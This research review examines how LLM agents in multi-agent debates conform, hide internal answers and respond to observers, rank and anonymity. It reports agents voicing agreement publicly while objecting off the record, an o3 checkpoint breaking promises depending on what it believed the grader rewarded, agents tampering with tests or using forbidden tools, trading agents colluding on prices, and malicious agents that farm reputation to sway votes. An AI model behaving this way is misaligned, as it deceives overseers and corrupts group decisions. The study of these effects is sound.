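A low score is even harder to interpret than a high one. In one control, a coordinator ordered every agent to state the wrong bridge whatever it believed, and the agents complied almost every time. Nothing about the order could have persuaded them, yet the score for their own bridge fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other models. An agent that merely obeys may not compute its own answer, which would leave no answer to detect. Llama's score of 0.03 therefore doesn't show that the majority had convinced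 it.

An earlier attempt by Ni and Zou to read the multiple-choice letter that a model privately preferred had failed in a similar way. They tested the method on 1,000 cases where a coordinator had dictated a different letter, so the stated and preferred letters were known to differ. The method never ranked the model's own letter first. Without this check, they might have concluded that every agent that changed its letter had sincerely changed its mind. They also dropped a planned version with people as the bridges after it failed the checks they had set in advance.

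The signal is also faint. With the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100, the score was 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and zero in the other three models. An older reading method rarely found the bridge in the same layers. The questions came from the 3% to 9% of facts in the main dataset for which a model knew both steps. On questions about capital cities, agents in three of the four models never gave in to the majority. Still, there is solid evidence that many agents that adopt a wrong majority answer continue to compute part of the right one.

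### Answers that change before the argument

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, used a simpler internal measure. They stopped an agent after it read its peers' messages but before it wrote any reasoning, added the opening of its final-answer line, and checked which option the model gave the highest probability. They compared three debating copies of a model to three copies that each reconsidered the same question alone for the same number of rounds.

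Among answers that changed during debate, this forced choice already matched the answer the agent then wrote in 65% of cases for Qwen3.5-9B, 52% for Llama-3.1-8B and 49% for Gemma-4-E4B. When agents working alone changed their answers, the figures were 22%, 35% and 13%. Much of the reasoning in a debate transcript therefore follows a choice the model already favoured after reading the others, so the written argument is often not how the agent changed its mind.

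This early switch may not be deference to rank. In another test, Batra and colleagues introduced a peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, and described its record on similar questions as strong, poor or unknown. The stated record influenced all three models more than the title did. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. A reputation for being right can evidently influence the agents that are listening, whether or not the speaker has anything to gain from it.

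On questions of policy and morality, such as whether legislators should face strict term limits or whether a school should separate pupils by ability, the difference between internal and written answers seems to be the reverse of that in the promotion committee. For Qwen3.5-9B, the only model with this breakdown, the internal answers, given as forced choices, changed 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the written ones. A reader of the transcript would therefore have underestimated how much the internal answers had moved.

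On the same kinds of question, agents' forced choices changed up to 19 percentage points less often in debate than without any communication. This counts against the idea that peers persuaded the agents, who then didn't admit it in their written answers. Suppose the forced choice changed in 30% of debates and the written answer in 12%. The internal answer would look much more open to persuasion than the written one. But if the forced choice changed in 49% of cases when the agent saw no peers, persuasion can't explain the changes, and the peers' messages would seem to have made the forced choice more stable.

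More likely, a forced choice on a question with no right answer is an unstable guess. The written answer is more stable because the agent reasons before giving it and can see its previous answer throughout. Hiding the previous answer would test this. If the written answers then changed about as often as the forced choices, consistency with earlier words would explain the gap.

### Overstated agreement and understated change

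In the promotion, manuscript and climate debates, junior agents sided with the senior agents in 49% of public answers when agreeing was to their advantage, but in only 18% of answers off the record. The public transcripts alone would therefore overstate their agreement. The transcripts of the policy debates would mislead in the other direction, because the written answers stayed the same while the forced choices changed.

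The prompts in Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues' experiment describe a reader who will reward agreement, which pulls the public answer towards the other agent. In the debates of Batra and colleagues, nobody rewards agreement, and the pull probably comes from the agent's own earlier answer. Public deliberation can therefore exaggerate agreement when a powerful participant has a known preference, and hide changes in an agent's position when its earlier answer is the strongest influence on what it writes.

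A softer tone can also make agents seem to change their positions more than they do. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) found that debating agents ended with the option they had started with 92% to 97% of the time. When the researchers forced a peer to keep up a substantive disagreement, agents changed their option in 7.7% of cases, hardly more than the 6.4% in ordinary debates. But one of the two models tested this way, Qwen3.8-27B, endorsed its own earlier wording much less strongly afterwards, even though it kept its answer. These agents changed their answers far less often than most of those that faced Ni and Zou's scripted majorities, so how often agents give way in one kind of debate is a poor guide to how often they will in another.

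Agreement can mislead even when every agent's internal and written answers match, because agents that have read each other tend to make the same mistakes. Batra and colleagues express this as a number of effective voters. For three agents it is

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents in being right or wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the three count as three. If ρ is 0.95, they count as 1.03. On questions where the agents had disagreed at the start, twelve rounds of debate left between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 among agents that worked alone. After three rounds, unanimous wrong answers were also 3 to 7 percentage points more common in debate. Three agents that agree after a long debate provide little more evidence than one.

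The off-the-record answer, the bridge and the forced choice are all candidates for what an agent privately "thinks", and none is clearly the right one. The off-the-record answer is written for a different reader, the bridge is a single step in a calculation, and the forced choice is a guess the agent has to make early. None of these studies compared an off-the-record answer with an internal reading of the same agent, but the promotion committee would be a useful place to do it. If the forced choice was against promotion just before the agent voted for it in public, the model would seem to be still computing the off-the-record objection in the sponsor's presence. If the forced choice already favoured promotion, the objection would look more like something the model writes only when the story calls for it to confide in someone.

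## Which findings about human transparency carry over to AI agents

A human remedy such as a secret ballot may not work in a debate between agents, even when the debate reads like a human meeting. Three questions help to decide whether it will: does the same pattern appear in agents, does it have the same cause, and does the same remedy help?

In the jar experiment in Zurich, voters hid how poor their evidence was when an observer could read the discussion. Agents also leave information unsaid, even when nobody is rating them. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave groups of agents puzzles that psychologists call hidden profiles. In one puzzle, four agents must choose a place of refuge. All four receive the same seven facts, which favour the wrong place. Each also receives one fact that the others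 don't, such as that a dam upstream is about to release water. The right choice becomes clear only when the agents combine these separate facts.

On three such puzzles, groups of GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 23% of the time after discussion, compared with 73% for a single agent that had all the facts. The figures for people were 39% and 60%.

The agents could use the missing facts once they had them. On a set of 18 puzzles, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 4% to 93% when the software made every agent state everything it knew in its first message. Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail to consider what others might know but have not yet said. This failure is probably only part of the cause, because telling the agents that they held different information raised their accuracy on the three puzzles to just 37%.

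A fixed procedure worked much better, raising accuracy on the 18 puzzles from 4% to 80%. Each agent had to share one or two facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then sum up the evidence before voting. Hiding the discussion from an observer, which helped the voters in Zurich, would not have helped these agents because they had no observer.

Some newer models may hardly need the procedure. *AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026) reports a similar four-agent test by Anthropic in which groups of most models still chose correctly only about 17% to 36% of the time, but groups of Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time.

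### Conformity under observation

People follow a mistaken majority less often when they answer privately. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested whether agents do the same by staging a vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. They gave a model a private preference for one fruit and told it that other members of the meeting preferred the alternative. They then added one sentence telling the model either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see its name and vote.

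Naming the voters raised conformity in four of six models. Adding that the vote would count in the model's performance review raised it in five. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but reacted strongly to the review. Telling the models that the same team would keep working together also raised conformity in four, and a fifth already conformed every time.

The pattern therefore appears in agents, at least in these models, which are old by late-2026 standards. The cause must differ from the cause in humans, since nobody was going to review the models' performance. The added sentence described a character with a boss, and the models continued the text to fit that character.

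Some models may also have recognised what the experiment was testing. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), models took a version of Asch's test in which a unanimous group gave wrong answers. None conformed when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When it did, gpt-oss-120B began to conform, although two Llama models still didn't. A model that has read about Asch's result can evidently reproduce it when the experiment is named. Bito and colleagues didn't name an experiment, but a vote about fruit with a sentence about secrecy does little to hide what is being tested.

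Models can also appear to conform for a reason that doesn't require an audience. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) let six small open models answer a question, showed them six lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again. Hu and Qu kept the wrong answer the same and changed who appeared to be giving it.

| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers it abandoned |
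|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| The wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The models seem to have treated the lines as evidence, which Deutsch and Gerard call informational influence. Most of this effect is not fear of standing out, a form of normative influence, because the lines had no author who could disapprove. In a smaller test, the models abandoned 97% of their correct answers after bare assertions, but 52% when a label called the same text an unrelated random string. Even 52% is high for text labeled as random, so they weighed the evidence badly.

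A secret ballot should therefore help only with the smaller part of the problem. It hides the agent's vote from the reader its role gives it a reason to please, but the agent still sees the other agents' answers. Collecting each agent's vote before it reads the others' answers removes both influences, but also prevents the agents from learning from each other before they vote.

### Rank and inexperience

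After learning that outsiders would read the transcripts, newcomers to the Federal Open Market Committee withdrew from unscripted discussion more than veterans did. An ordinary AI agent has no career stages. The nearest equivalent is a label that ranks one agent below another, and such a label has surprisingly little effect by itself.

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) describes groups of three agents working on a logic puzzle, with one agent labelled the instructor and the others students. The instructors did not dominate, and group performance fell more during discussion when the instructor had started with the right answer than when it had started with a wrong one. This may be partly because a group that starts with a correct answer has more room to get worse.

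*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) varied the authority behind a workplace norm from a few people's casual remarks to an executive's order. Average conformity across eight models stayed between 80% and 88%, with no upward trend. Anthropic had swarms of agents develop computer games. Naming one agent chief executive and telling the rest to take assignments from it made little difference to the results, which were bad either way.

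Signs of competence influence agents more than rank does. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), conformity to a wrong majority rose from 13.3% to 23.5% when its members held a safety credential, and fell by about ten percentage points when they lacked one. Batra and colleagues likewise found that a peer's record influenced agents more than a professor's title.

The junior agents that Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues studied rarely split their votes unless they had something to gain by agreeing. In the promotion, manuscript and climate debates, then, they were responding to their dependence on the other agent, and not merely to being junior.

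A senior role does not make an agent independent either. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents decided whether to accept papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. An area chair read the paper and four reviews and made a recommendation, and a program chair then made the final decision. Three vague reviews argued against the conference's actual decision, and one detailed review argued for it. The agents followed the vague majority 48% of the time overall, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3.

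The real decision may have been wrong, so some of this could be good judgement. But the agents sided with the majority 17 percentage points more often than they reached the same verdict from the paper alone. Telling them to judge independently, and to overrule recommendations that merely counted votes, lowered the rate from 48% to 28% and removed this gap. But it also made them less likely to follow a detailed majority that agreed with the real decision (91%, down from 99%).

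The finding about newcomers therefore carries over when the prompt describes what a junior stands to lose, but not when it gives only the character's rank. Even where the finding carries over, the result may come from the role. A closer test would keep the stake fixed and vary how long the character has been in the job.

### Preparation

Publicity also led new committee members to bring more data to the prepared part of the meeting. In the two experiments where AI agents were told they were being monitored, what they argued or disclosed changed little.

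Neither experiment measured preparation directly, but doing so would be easy. Xie and colleagues gave their agents no documents at the start, only tools for opening files, so the logs record whether a chair ever opened the minority's review. Researchers could add a notice about observers to half the runs and count the files the agents open.

Even if watched agents did read more, the cause would probably differ. A committee member gives up evenings to read, partly for the good opinion of colleagues. An agent gives up nothing, though its developer or client pays for the extra work. How much it reads and reasons depends on its training, its instructions and a setting that the developer controls, which Xie and colleagues left at medium. A developer who wants better preparation can raise the setting or require the agent to open every file, without giving it an audience.

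### Rewarding results or transcripts

Prat showed that observing experts' actions rather than the results can lead them to do what an able expert would be expected to do instead of following their own evidence. The closest parallel for a model is in training, where a grader can reward either a correct result or a convincing transcript.

Suppose a model's evidence gives an unusual answer a two-thirds chance of being right and the usual answer one third. A grader that checks results will reward the unusual answer 67% of the time and the usual one 33%, so it trains the model to follow its evidence. Another grader reads only the reasoning, and finds a case for the usual answer convincing 80% of the time and a case for the unusual one 50%, so it trains the model to give the usual answer.

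The evidence is uneven across the steps of this analogy.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model's conduct can depend on what it believes a grader rewards | Tested. Højmark and colleagues changed this belief in copies of o3, and their honesty changed |
| A grader that favours pleasing answers produces more of them, including false ones | Largely tested. Shapira and colleagues found this when reward models selected among answers |
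| A model rewarded for results will be honest about how it got them | Doubtful. The late o3 checkpoint usually broke a promise in order to finish its task |
| Training on results produces more honest reasoning than training the same model on transcripts | Neither of these experiments compared the two |

The analogy is weakest at the third step. Prat's expert can improve the result only by being right. A software agent may also be able to tamper with the test, copy the answer or use a forbidden tool, and a grader that sees only the result will reward all of these. Hiding the transcript from the grader removes the pressure on the agent to write something convincing, but it also prevents the grader from noticing the cheating.

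A developer can read a transcript without including it in the reward, and reading alone doesn't change the weights. Prat's employer doesn't have this option, because the expert's payoff is the employer's opinion, and the employer can't watch the expert without forming one. But it is hard to keep reading and training fully separate. If the developer repeatedly discards versions whose transcripts look bad, the transcripts still influence the next model.

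### Meetings out of view

Swank and Visser predicted that committee members who must deliberate in public will meet privately beforehand and then stage a united discussion. Agents can also settle matters in a private channel if they have one. *AI AgentTrust & Governance* describes a trading experiment in which agents arrived at a price floor by the third round. After the researchers removed all private chats, the agents still used the public order book to align their prices to the penny.

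Those agents were setting prices, so their agreement does not show that they cared about looking competent. The experiment is more informative about the remedy of closing private channels. This is easier with agents than with people, who can always meet privately, but it may not be enough when agents can coordinate through the public record.

Copies of one model may present a united front without communicating at all, because they start with the same weights and often the same instructions. Outsiders therefore need to know how many of the agents share a model at least as much as whether the agents have talked in private. Similarly, with Lukyanov and Salakhov's human panels, outsiders needed to know only the number of experts with each leaning to interpret the panel's reports. For a debate between agents, the equivalent is the number of agents running on each model, which an operator could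 publish without revealing which agent wrote what.

### Removing names from a debate

Anonymity has a well-tested counterpart in multi-agent debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, examined what agents do after a disagreement. In the basic set-up, five copies of one model answer a question, and each then sees its own answer and that of one peer before answering again. When the two answers differ, Choi and colleagues measure

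- conformity, the probability that the agent's new answer is the peer's old answer
- obstinacy, the probability that the agent's new answer is its own old answer.

The two needn't add up to one, since the agent can also switch to a third answer. A large gap between them might mean that the agent is biased towards its peer, or just that it had never been sure of its own answer. To separate these, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as an amount of support for each possible answer. Reading an answer adds support for it, and the amount added may depend on whose answer it is. If a is the support before reading, w is the support added and T is the total afterwards, then

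conformity = (a_peer + w_peer) / T

obstinacy = (a_own + w_own) / T

and the gap between them is

conformity − obstinacy = (a_peer − a_own) / T + (w_peer − w_own) / T.

The first term, the belief difference, depends on what the agent already thought of the two answers. The second, the identity bias, is the extra weight an answer gets because of who gave it.

Suppose an agent starts with 3 units of support for its own answer and 2 for its peer's. Reading adds 1 unit to its own answer and 4 to the peer's, bringing the total to 10. Its conformity is 0.6 and its obstinacy 0.4, so the gap is +0.2, although it first preferred its own answer. The belief difference contributes −0.1 and the identity bias +0.3. If each answer had gained 2.5 units instead, the gap would have been −0.1, and the agent would more often have kept its answer.

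They propose removing the labels. The standard prompt introduces one answer as the agent's "most recent opinion" and the other as another agent's. The anonymous prompt calls them Agent Opinion 1 and Agent Opinion 2, in random order. An agent that can't tell which answer is its own can't weight it differently for that reason, so the identity bias should disappear. The belief difference should also average out to zero among copies of one model, because for every copy that prefers A and meets B, there should be another that prefers B and meets A.

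On 272 questions from a professional medicine exam, the gaps changed as follows.

| Model | Gap with labels | Gap without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.608 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.435 | 0.027 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.236 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.151 | −0.157 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.082 | −0.067 |

With labels, Qwen2.5 32B adopted its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%, compared with 51% and 49% without them. Across five models and four sets of questions, the labels shifted agents towards the peer in 18 of 20 cases, and both exceptions involved Mistral. The bias grew in a second round of debate and was smaller when agents had different personas or several peers.

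The comparison is flawed, however, because the standard prompt always puts the agent's own answer first and the peer's last, whereas the anonymous prompt shuffles them. If models favour whatever they read last, some of what Choi and colleagues attribute to identity is an effect of position. Shuffling the answers while keeping the labels would show how much.

The direction of the effect is also less general than 18 out of 20 suggests. The labels made agents less stubborn in most of these debates, but the "self" label made Gemma 3 12B more stubborn in the latitude experiment. The experiments differ in several ways. For example, the debating agents read a peer's full reasoning, while Gemma read a short piece of advice.

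### Why this is not a secret ballot

A secret ballot protects voters from being penalized for an unpopular vote, because nobody can trace the vote to them. Removing names from a debate between agents does not work this way, because the standard prompt gave the agents no career, no evaluator and no reason to fear a peer's opinion, yet they gave way to their peers. Removing names affects how an agent reads the other answers rather than what it expects to happen after it replies.

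Blind marking is a closer human parallel, since it stops examiners from marking a famous student more generously. But an examiner would still recognise her own essay. People can't easily forget which opinion was theirs, so removing the "self" label is a remedy available only for agents.

Removing the labels improved how the agents behaved in the debate, but accuracy stayed about the same overall in the three models that Choi and colleagues compared. On the medicine questions, it made Qwen2.5 32B 64% less likely to abandon a right answer for a peer's wrong one, and only 15% less likely to correct its own wrong answer after seeing a right one. Their model of belief predicts little change in accuracy, because removing the labels adds no new evidence. The final answer also comes from a majority vote, which a few changed answers often won't alter.

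Names can also carry useful information, for instance when one agent is an expert. Choi and colleagues found no sign that agents used this information. The agents followed a peer with a doctor's persona 52% of the time and one with a general assistant's persona 64% of the time, and removing names reduced both rates by a third. But the two personas were about equally accurate, so this was a weak test of whether agents use names to identify expertise. Anonymity could do harm in a group with a real expert.

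### A score that others keep

An agent can have a reputation without caring about it. In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps a score for each debating agent from one task to the next and uses it to weight the agent's answers.

Past performance alone is a risky guide to which agents to trust. In one example, ten agents have to find the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents give the right answer, (3, −1), and three malicious ones with excellent records give (3, 1). If each malicious agent has a weight of 5 and each honest one a weight of 2, the wrong answer wins by 15 to 14. An attacker can arrange this by having its agents answer honestly until their scores are high, much like a seller who builds a good reputation in order to exploit it.

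MiniRep therefore also examines each current answer. It scores the answer by its agreement with the others and by a small language model's assessment of its content, while a separate program checks for suspicious behaviour. It caps the combined influence of agents that run on the same model. After the vote, it updates every agent's record. On competition mathematics problems, MiniRep answered 62.0% correctly under attack, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. It beat every alternative in 84 of 112 test conditions on these problems. The conditions combined seven kinds of attack with different mixes of models and different choices of corrupted agents. Without attacks, its results were mixed across the three sets of tasks.

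Among people, reputation helps others decide whom to trust and gives the person a reason to behave well. MiniRep does only the first. Its honest agents don't need to know that a score exists, and when malicious agents exploit it, the attacker does the planning. To find out whether an agent cares about its score, researchers would have to tell it what the score is and what raises it, then see whether its answers change.

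If they did change, the system might work less well. MiniRep rates current answers partly by agreement, without access to the correct solution. An agent that adapted to this would have an incentive to say what it expected the others to say, like the engineer whose colleagues are the only check on her report.

### The reputation of developers and clients

Somebody's reputation is usually at stake when an agent speaks. If an agent negotiating for a company breaks a promise, the other side will stop trusting the company. If the agent does this for many client companies, they will blame its developer. Zhang and colleagues note that customers can already rate agent products on Amazon's marketplace, as they rate other goods.

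A lawyer negotiating for a client has both the client's reputation and her own to protect, which restrains her. With an ordinary AI agent, the restraint has to come from the client's instructions or the developer's training. A cautious answer may therefore reflect the developer's concern for its reputation, instilled in training months earlier, without the agent representing that concern.

A model does not automatically protect its developer's interests. The late o3 checkpoint usually sided with its grader over OpenAI's leadership when it had learned that the two disagreed about honesty.

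Reputation also restrains a developer only if clients can trace a failure to its product, and a chain of agents makes this hard. With the vague majority and no added instructions, the program chair in Xie and colleagues' experiment endorsed the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 decisions. A client who saw only the final decision would blame the program chair for the area chair's mistake, much as Levy's public can't tell which committee member to blame. Publishing the transcripts would help, but if clients read them, the developer would also have a reason to train its agents to produce transcripts that look good. The developer would then have the career concern that the agent lacks.

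### What memory and a lasting identity restore

A reputation has four parts: a bearer that persists, a benefit to the bearer from being well thought of, an audience that is unsure what the bearer is like, and conduct that gives the audience some evidence. An ordinary agent lacks the first two. Memory and a fixed identity largely restore the first, because the agent's record then carries over from one day to the next and others can hold it to what it said.

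The benefit doesn't return automatically, because a long memory gives an agent a record but doesn't by itself give it career concerns. A system such as MiniRep gives a well-regarded agent more influence, and a marketplace might give it more work, but these rewards affect the agent's conduct only if its conduct depends on having influence or work. Training could create that dependence by rewarding the agent across many tasks and making the number of tasks depend on its standing. An instruction to protect its standing might also create it.

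### What each source predicts

Removing labels, hiding an earlier answer and changing the reader affect different parts of an agent's input, so they can help separate the three possible sources of image management. The table lists what we would expect from each source.

| Change | Approval-seeking learned from feedback | Consistency with a persona and earlier words | Awareness of evaluation and graders | Observed |
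|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the names | Less yielding, if deference to users extends to peers | Less clinging to the agent's own answer | No change, unless names hint at the test's purpose | Less yielding in 18 of 20 cases (Choi and colleagues) |
| Hide the agent's earlier answer | Little change | More yielding | Little change | More yielding in three of four models, less in Llama (Ni and Zou) |
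| Change the observer | No change if it is a fixed habit | Change if the role gives a reason to care who is reading | Change if the new reader seems to be a grader | Little effect from bare notices, and more conformity in named ballots in four of six models (Bito and colleagues) |
| Change beliefs about the grader | No change | No change | Large change | Broken promises ranged from 9% to 87% in a late o3 checkpoint (Højmark and colleagues) |
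| Remove the career from the role | No change | Fewer concessions in public | No change, unless the career hints at the test's purpose | Split votes fell from 39.9% to 2.8% (Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues) |

Changing the model's beliefs about the grader gives the clearest answer, because only one source should produce a large effect. The results are hardest to interpret when the observer changes, since the model could behave differently because the new reader matters to the character it is playing or because that reader looks like a new grader.

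The result of removing names fits approval-seeking better than consistency, though the order of the answers may explain part of it. Hiding the earlier answer supports consistency in three models, but Llama showed the opposite result, so a developer can't assume which effect an untested model will show. When Ni and Zou removed the earlier turn altogether, so that each model answered for the first time after hearing its peers, Qwen3.5-4B gave in 62% of the time, well below the 89% when a placeholder replaced its answer. The placeholder text, "(answer submitted)", may therefore have had some effect itself.
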